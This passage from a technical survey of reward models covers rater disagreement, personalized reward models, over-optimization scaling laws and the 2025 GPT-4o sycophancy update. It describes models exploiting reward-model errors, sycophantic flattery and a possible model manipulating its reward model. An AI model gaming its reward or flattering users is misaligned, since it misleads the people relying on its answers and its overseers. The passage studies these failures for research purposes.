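The method clearly brought the models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. For padding, the models chose the longer version less often, but the evidence that they agreed with people more is weak. For lists and flattery, disagreement may have increased. The new training pairs always put the feature in the losing response, so they lower the feature's score whether or not people like it. This helps when the model favors the feature more than people do, but does harm when the model already matches their preferences. Developers therefore need to measure what people prefer before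 trying to correct the model.

Training against padding, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The models then chose the response with more jargon in just over 23% of pairs, close to the 20.9% for people. They chose the padded response in 45.2% of pairs, still well above the 33.7% for people. Average scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

Sharma and colleagues reduced flattery without retraining the reward model by beginning its input with a short dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. When they used the model's scores to choose among several responses, the chosen responses were more truthful with the dialogue than without it. This suggests that the model could already distinguish truthful responses to some extent but gave truthfulness too little weight by default.

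To address raters rewarding misplaced agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using broader groups of annotators and balancing the training data between valid and invalid user claims. They did not test either approach.

*IsoVRBench* trained reward models on 160,000 pairs of original and edited videos, which needed no human labels because the original was always the right answer. One of these models beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on a separate test, VBench-2.0, although VideoReward started from the same base model and trained on a larger set of human comparisons. Combining the two kinds of data worked better still. Further training on the edited pairs raised VideoReward's accuracy from 56.3% to 63.5% on VBench-2.0 and from 66.4% to 69.0% on another test, MJ-Bench-Video.

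## Studies of disagreement: one score for raters who differ

When raters disagree about two outputs, most tests count the majority's choice, or one rater's, as the right answer. This works well if the other raters made mistakes, but people also choose differently because they want different things. A reward model gives each output only one score, so its training has to combine their preferences. In theory, the model ranks outputs by how often each one beats the others, so it can put an output first even though most raters prefer another. In practice, reward models also give little indication of which outputs raters disagree about.

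### How training combines conflicting preferences

Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same request. 60% like A best, then B, then C. The other 40% like B best, then C, then A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of comparisons against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. C averages 20%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model trained on all these choices together ranks the answers by their average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The model ranks B first, so it correctly predicts only 40% of the choices between A and B.

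The result follows from the training loss, which is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance of beating each of the others, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score. In this example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points above A and 1.5 points above C.

| Pair | Raters who choose the first answer | Model's prediction |
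|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A held-out test wouldn't make the problem obvious, because the model would match 67% of choices across the three pairs, which is an ordinary score. A judge that ranked A first, B second and C third would match 73%.

The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often, that there is unlimited data, and that the model can give any answer any score. The first assumption matters because if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the model would put A first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Real datasets rarely meet this condition, because the pairs depend on which responses a language model generated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model's possible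 outputs are practically endless and change during training.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first.

### What choices leave out about payoffs

Passing over A can be right, because 40% of the raters like it least. Suppose A's supporters value A at 10 and B at 9, while the other raters value B at 10 and A at 0. The average value is then 6 for A and 9.4 for B, so B is the better choice for the group. But if A's supporters value B at only 1 and the other raters value it at only 2, every rater still makes the same choice between A and B, yet B's average falls to 1.4 and A is much better.

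Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average payoffs from choices like these, even with unlimited data. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but could leave poorer students without information they need to afford college.

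Averaging works better when disagreement is a kind of random noise. The reward model generally ranks outputs by their average payoffs if each rater's valuation of an output differs from the average by a random amount drawn from the same distribution for every output. The college example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

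### How much raters differ

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers asked them to include some that were controversial or touched on their values. In the first round of each conversation, participants rated responses from up to four models on a sliding scale.

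The models' ranking depended on where the participants came from. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since rankings based on 100 people varied a lot from sample to sample. The researchers also simulated letting one group pick a model for everybody. When only men or only white people chose, people outside the group tended to be less satisfied with the result.

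In the US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the times it appeared. Participants chose from up to four responses, so 45% is well above chance, but it means most of them preferred another response.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used a larger sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who compared 28 language models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

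Each demographic group made about 2,000 comparisons, so random slips by individuals should largely cancel out. The age gap is therefore good evidence that some disagreement is lasting. However, participants chose their own topics, so some of the gap could come from older and younger people asking about different things. The groups also agreed on a lot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was very likely the best model overall.

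Ordinary comparisons may hide some disagreement because the responses are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, though each person made only about 14 such choices, so chance probably explains some of the variation. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

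If every response is secular, a religious rater can't show a preference for anything else. The researchers found that simply asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment collection, in which at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

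### Why raters disagree, and whether reward models notice

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which raters had only slight preferences.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

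| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, raters compared two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. People could reasonably prefer either, and the researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference instead of error. But they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters to judge the pairs again, so they can't rule out that some disagreement comes from raters whose own preferences change from day to day.

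Reward models barely distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they disagreed. When most raters called a tie, the average gap was 0.86 points. A small gap is therefore a better sign that raters have no preference than that they disagree.

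This limits the use of calibration described earlier, in which a developer sends pairs with small score gaps to a person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether small gaps could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. Six reward models, including two large public ones, had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer who checked only the pairs with small gaps would miss many of those that people disagree about most.

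### Comparisons between demographic groups

A natural test would measure how often a reward model predicts each demographic group's held-out choices and how often members of that group agree with each other. Two studies from 2025 compare groups in other ways.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of different groups of people. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group did. But on questions from US surveys, the models tended to match the same groups best. When the groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Adding instructions to steer the models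 towards a particular group didn't fix the mismatch.

These results are hard to translate into accuracy, because score gaps aren't meant to show how many people hold an opinion. A reward model that gave all answers similar scores would match whichever groups are most divided, even if it had learned nothing about them. That could be one reason different models match the same groups.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences in average scores between groups in every reward model tested. A difference in average scores doesn't show that a model predicts one group's choices less accurately than another's.

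### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is to have the model predict a distribution of scores for each output, so that a divisive output gets a wide range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, combined without labels showing which was which. One version of the method detected the conflict between the two sets. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data alone and 77% with the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% with the combined data.

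The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model did so on 32.1% when they used its average score, but on only 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The distributional model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

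Pessimism makes sense when one of the conflicting standards is safety. It would be less useful for matters of taste, because it favours outputs that nobody dislikes over outputs that many people love.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested distributional models on disagreement between people. They trained their versions on every rater's answer, including ties and the strength of each preference. The table lists each model's accuracy in predicting individual raters' choices, then its AUC for identifying strongly disputed pairs.

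| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, trained on majority labels | 66.3%, 0.46 | 68.3%, 0.48 |
| Earlier distributional method | 53.3%, 0.55 | 57.4%, 0.57 |
| New method, mean and spread | 66.4%, 0.62 | 68.4%, 0.58 |
| New method, probability of each rating | – | 65.9%, 0.65 |

The new methods identified disputed pairs better than a single score did, but not well. An AUC of 0.62 means that if we pick one disputed pair and one other pair at random, the model ranks the disputed one as more divisive 62% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed, which is to be expected because knowing that people are divided doesn't help predict an unknown rater's choice.

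### Fitting a reward model to one person

Personalized reward models are designed to predict each person's choices from that person's earlier ones. In principle, they could predict choices more accurately than any single score can when raters disagree. In the example with answers A, B and C, a model given each rater's group could predict every choice.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. In their own method, a language model guesses the reasons for a user's past choices, keeps the guesses that help predict other choices by that user, and writes a description of the person. Their best prompted judge without personal information scored 56.7% on the Chatbot Arena users and 54.4% on the PRISM participants. With examples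 of the user's earlier choices, selected for how well they helped prediction, it scored 62.0% and 57.8%. The margin of error is about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and just over 1 point for PRISM, so the PRISM gain is more certain.

Giving the same judge a PRISM participant's demographic details instead didn't help (53.9%), though smaller judges gained 1 to 3 points from them. A person's past choices seem more informative than age, religion or nationality, at least for a capable judge.

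The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which five prompted judges disagreed strongly. They also had little data on each person, with a median of 7 comparisons for Chatbot Arena and 22 for PRISM. Using data from similar people can help. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalized benchmarks, and about 3% more when the model scores each response several times and uses the preferences of similar users.

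*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these wishes and another that was meant to ignore them. Human checkers scored the answers on how well they met the person's wishes, and the averages were about 4.9 out of 5 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second.

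Gemini 3 Flash, prompted to judge without any information about the user, achieved the highest accuracy on any of the benchmark's three subject areas, 75.9%. The models designed for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. But the benchmark has only one question per person, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices by the same user. These scores are therefore weak evidence about how well such methods work when they have those choices to learn from.

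A judge that knows nothing about the person can score 76% on personal preferences, partly because many of the wishes are things most people would want. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.6, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones.

Adding a user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. When a separate model first listed the user's likely wishes from this history, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. The history evidently contains useful information that ordinary reward models can't extract on their own. However, the benchmark tests whether a model can recognize an answer written to fit a list of wishes, not whether it can predict which answer the person would have chosen.

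### Noise or different payoffs

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions, which is noise, from disagreement caused by personal beliefs and experience. If most disagreement is noise, combining many raters' judgments improves the verdict. In the summary project, a group of raters predicted another rater's choice better than one rater did, and researchers who discussed a comparison nearly always ended up agreeing. Both findings support the view that most disagreement is noise.

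If people have different payoffs, the average may not match anyone's. Half of users might want a 50-word answer and half a 350-word one, and a chatbot trained on their combined choices could end up writing answers of a length that neither half likes. In the economists' model, payoffs belong to the person making the decision, so a score averaged over other people measures something different. A company that has to give everyone the same answer may still need an average, but as the college example shows, choices alone may not reveal the best compromise.

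In most collections, we can't tell how much of each kind of disagreement there is. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair on which raters split evenly. Every rater might be choosing at random, half might always prefer A and half always prefer B, or nobody might have a preference but the form requires an answer. With one anonymous forced choice per rater, all three cases produce the same data, however many raters take part. Yet the three cases call for different responses: collecting more opinions, personalizing the output, or asking the user for more information.

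Asking the same raters twice can separate noise from lasting differences, as in the disagreement deconvolution. Suppose two different raters disagree on 35% of pairs, while a rater who sees the same pair again reverses the choice 20% of the time. The two rates would be equal if all disagreement were noise, and nobody would reverse a choice if all of it were lasting. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap, here 15 points, is exactly the part due to lasting differences between people. This holds only if raters don't just remember their first answer and both rates come from the same kinds of pairs. Reversals can be common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

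Allowing ties shows when raters have no preference. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. If they had been required to pick a winner, most of their choices on trust, ethics and safety might have been arbitrary.

Repeated choices still can't show whether raters who consistently disagree value outcomes differently or whether some of them keep making the same mistake. A rater who never checks doses will miss the same misplaced decimal point both times, and a model personalized for that rater would learn not to penalize it.

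## Optimization experiments and deployed systems: selecting outputs by their score

Developers use reward models mainly to select high-scoring outputs, through best-of-n or reinforcement learning. A reward model with a high agreement rate on ordinary outputs may still select poorly, because an output can get a top score by being good or by being overrated. In experiments, quality usually rises at first as developers select more strongly for the score, then levels off or falls. Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n fairly well, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well.

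### Why top scores are often too high

Suppose each output's score is its true value to people plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring of two random outputs is then the better one 75% of the time, which would be a good result on most of the tests described earlier. But if we generate 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its score is on average about 3.5 points above the mean, while its true value is only about 1.8 points above. The rest is error, because outputs with errors that raise their scores are more likely to rank first.

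If all errors were like this, stronger selection would still improve quality, though by less than the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that with normally distributed errors, the expected true value always rises with the score. For each point of score, it rises by the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors, which is half a point in this example. Stronger selection can lower quality only if the reward model makes a different kind of error.

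Suppose one output in 1,000 has a feature that the reward model overrates so much that any output with it gets the top score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an output, so the problem would barely affect the results of a held-out test. But a developer who generates 10 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick an overrated output about 1% of the time. This rises to about 10% with 100 outputs and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so a feature that was rare at the start can become common.

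### Quality rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained several language models against an early version of their summary reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the original model. Human raters then compared the new summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters' preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

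The problem also occurs with scores that aren't learned. When the researchers used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, which measures shared wording, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive, so Bai and colleagues used a second reward model as a check. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained language models to score highly on one and scored the outputs with the other. The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the one used for checking. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

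This check can detect only errors that the two reward models don't share. Both learned from the same group of crowdworkers, so if both overrated long answers, both scores would keep rising as the answers got longer. The scores may therefore separate only after people would have stopped seeing an improvement.

### A formula for the curve

Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the true reward and used them to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized against a small model and scored the results with the large one, which let them measure the whole curve without collecting human ratings.

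They measured how far optimization had moved the language model with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm in the drift penalty described earlier. It is 0 if the model hasn't changed. For best-of-n, it can be calculated from n alone, using natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

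best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit results up to n = 60,000.

The table works through the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not measurements.

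| Outputs generated (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few outputs. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β would double the peak reward and raise the number of outputs needed to reach it from about 150 to about 24 million. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models got larger, which suggests that larger models make fewer of the errors that optimization exploits.

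The fall is more gradual with reinforcement learning, where the formula returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice that distance for best-of-n. But reinforcement learning can also take a model much further. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a summary model with a KL divergence of 250, which best-of-n could reach only by generating about e^251 outputs. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because the same value doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in each.

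A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers tested only two sizes, though, and expected that a sufficiently capable model might actively manipulate the reward model, in which case the formulas might no longer hold.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the "true" reward came from another reward model. If raters favor a summary that only looks accurate, the large model may do the same, and the experiment would count that summary as a success. The curves therefore measure how well one model's scores match another's during optimization, and leave out any errors the large model learned from its raters.

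Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods of this kind. The study used GPT-4's choices in place of people's. Adding a correction for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

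### What more comparisons can buy

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

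Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the responses' true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so at best the developer can pick the best of those 2pM. This explains the part with M, because the expected maximum of a set of draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

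This theory assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about similar ones, but a real reward model generalizes. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new requests.

The highest true reward closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The square root of log M is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The researchers also found slow growth when they added noise that reversed about a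 third of the labels.

The formula also suggests how far to optimize. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer misses some of the possible gain, and if it is much larger, the extra optimization risks exploiting errors. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, for example, log(pM) is about 8, which best-of-n reaches at around 8,000 outputs. In practice nobody knows p, so developers can use the formula to adjust the limit as the data grow, but not to calculate it. Aouad and colleagues left for future work any tests with human preferences or with actual training of a language model.

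### Does benchmark accuracy predict the results?

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this held generally, developers could choose a reward model from its test results alone. Two later projects tested this idea.

Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different popular reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 requests. For each request, they paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-ranked one, then trained on these pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine new models with each other and with three models that had not received this training.

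Four of the nine new models were clearly better than the original, and a fifth was slightly better. The other four scored 2 to 6 points below it on the Arena scale, which is well within the margin of error. The best new model, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 38 points above the original, so we would expect voters to prefer it about 55% of the time. Larger reward models did not always produce better models. The one with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-scoring model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did much better than the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

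Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these results. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the results, possibly because errors that cancel out in a ranking still produce bad training pairs. Reward models that were not very weak on any category of request also tended to give better results, perhaps because training can exploit any weak spot.

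Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results. The researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high scores there, and correlations within such a narrow range are unreliable, so this doesn't show that doing well on RewardBench makes a reward model worse. Their own benchmark's correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain, because the 95% interval with nine models runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 and the researchers had many measures to choose from.

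Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models in their best-of-n experiment, where 113 of them chose among 16 responses to questions from seven existing tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The average quality of a model's chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2.

RewardBench 2 used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning to train Tülu 3 8B, an open language model that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The benchmark's scores identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. Some of these had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but had different later training, and others had learned only from comparisons based on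 different kinds of requests.

The two methods probably give different results partly because they move the outputs by different amounts. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the original model, and every response still comes from that model. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards outputs that neither the benchmark nor the reward model's training data covered. A reward model that shares the language model's later training may be better at judging what that model tends to write. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

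Even best-of-n can fail with few candidates. When Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 programs, many of the models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew. Automatic tests determined whether each program worked, so neither differences in taste nor an imperfect stand-in for human raters can explain the decline.

### Judges and people after training

Prompted judges are an inexpensive way to check whether training has improved a language model, but they may overrate the same things as the reward used in training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared how judges and people evaluated a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The reward combined a language model's grades against written criteria for each request, its overall grade for the response, and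 the results of programs that checked requirements such as word limits. It did not come from a model trained on comparisons.

Four prompted judges and three people compared anonymous responses to 150 requests. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

| Judge | Trained model better | Tie | Original better | Trained model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
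| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% | 80% |
| GLM-4.7 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 81% |
| Person 1 | 51.3% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 84% |
| Person 2 | 54.7% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 83% |
| Person 3 | 45.3% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 85% |

The prompted judges chose both the trained model and the original more often than the people did, because the people called more ties. When the people picked a winner, they favoured the trained model at least as strongly as the judges did. The table therefore gives no sign that the judges exaggerated the improvement, except by treating some small differences as real ones.

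This evidence is reassuring but limited. The people were volunteers from within the organization, without expert training, and Weng and colleagues describe the comparison as a diagnostic check. It covers one fairly weak starting model after about 800 training steps, so it can't show whether judges and people would still agree after much more optimization. The totals also don't show how often a judge and a person agreed on the same pair.

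### GPT-4o and Llama 4

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users in a trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

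OpenAI's explanation fits the experiments, but the case doesn't isolate a cause. The update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, but its account doesn't compare versions that differ in only one of these ways. It is also unclear whether the reward signals misrepresented what users liked. If users gave a thumbs-up to flattery because they enjoyed it at the time, even a perfectly accurate model of their ratings would have rewarded it.

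When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, also in April 2025, it advertised an experimental chat version's high score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. That version ranked second at the time. The version that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when it was added to the leaderboard. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized to optimize for human preference.

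In this case the score came from people, and they preferred the experimental version's answers. The gap in rank between the two versions shows how much a developer can gain by tailoring a model to a leaderboard's voters. It doesn't show that a reward model made an error, or even that one was involved. The ranks alone also can't show whether the downloadable version would have been more or less useful for practical work.

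### Limiting the drift

The drift penalty is a common remedy, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. For any given KL divergence, the penalty increased the small reward model's score without measurably increasing the true reward. A penalty can keep a developer from going far past the peak in true reward, but it didn't raise that peak in this setup. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

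The method a developer uses to keep the model from drifting during training may also matter. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, studied image generators trained on pairs of preferred and rejected images. The usual method rewards a generator for reproducing the preferred image more accurately than the rejected one. The generator can therefore improve on this measure just by getting worse at the rejected image, which may push its output away from realistic images. Han and colleagues added a term that also requires the generator to reproduce the preferred image well.

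On an artificial test that measured both preference and realism, the usual method scored 0.629 and the new one 0.899. Combining the usual method with ordinary training on the preferred images scored 0.857, so most of the improvement came from that combination and not from the new method's more elaborate formula. The researchers also point out that a score that only checks the spelling of text in an image can rise while the picture visibly deteriorates. The deterioration is harder to notice when a score covers the whole picture, even if drifting helped raise the score.

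### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect comparisons of the new model's outputs and retrain the reward model before continuing optimization. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The improvement remained in an experiment that kept the amount of data the same.

The formula for reinforcement learning shows why this could work. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the true reward becomes

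R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round to d = 7.4 ends with no gain. Splitting the same distance into four rounds gives a gain of about 5.1. This assumes that each new reward model scores its round's outputs as accurately as the first one scored the originals. That is probably optimistic, since Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when both responses had high scores.

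More recent support for collecting fresh comparisons is indirect. Experiments by Malik and colleagues in 2025 suggest that a reward model works best when its origins and training requests match those of the language model it trains, and fresh comparisons would help maintain that match. The theory of Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance.

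### Several reward models

An output that one reward model overrates may get an ordinary score from another, so developers can average the scores from several models or use the lowest. The title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Combining models can't correct errors they all make. In the one-word tests described earlier, the ten reward models agreed with each other much more than with people, which suggests that shared errors may be common.

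Signals of different kinds should share fewer errors. Weng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards, keeping everything else fixed. One of the rewards came from the Skywork reward model that topped RewardBench 2 in 2025. The table gives the results on a test of following precise instructions, which a program can check, and on a writing test.

| Reward used in training | Precise instructions | Writing |
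|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Written criteria and overall grade | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Written criteria, overall grade and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Training with the Skywork model alone improved the writing almost as much as the full combination did, but it made the trained model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Precise instructions were also the Skywork model's weakest category on RewardBench 2. Adding the programs further improved performance on the kind of requirement they check and made the reward more consistent. When the same responses were scored repeatedly, the share that switched between above and below average for their group fell from 18.6% to 11.8%.

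The programs can count words or find a forbidden phrase, but they can't check whether a factual claim is true or a recommendation is sound. For those, the combined reward still depends on a language model's judgment, and enough optimization could exploit that model's errors too.

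## Comparisons of raters' choices with later outcomes

Predicting raters' choices helps evaluate outcomes only if the choices reflect how good the outcomes are. Raters usually choose within minutes, before anyone has acted on the output. Their choices are a good guide when they can see or check what matters, but not when an answer's value depends on facts they don't have. In one experiment, people rated two shopping chatbots almost equally, but regretted their decisions nearly three times as often with one as with the other.

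### Choices made up on the spot

A choice can't measure a payoff if the rater has no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none, especially on questions about values. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later experiments found that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

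Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories.

| Category | What happens | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
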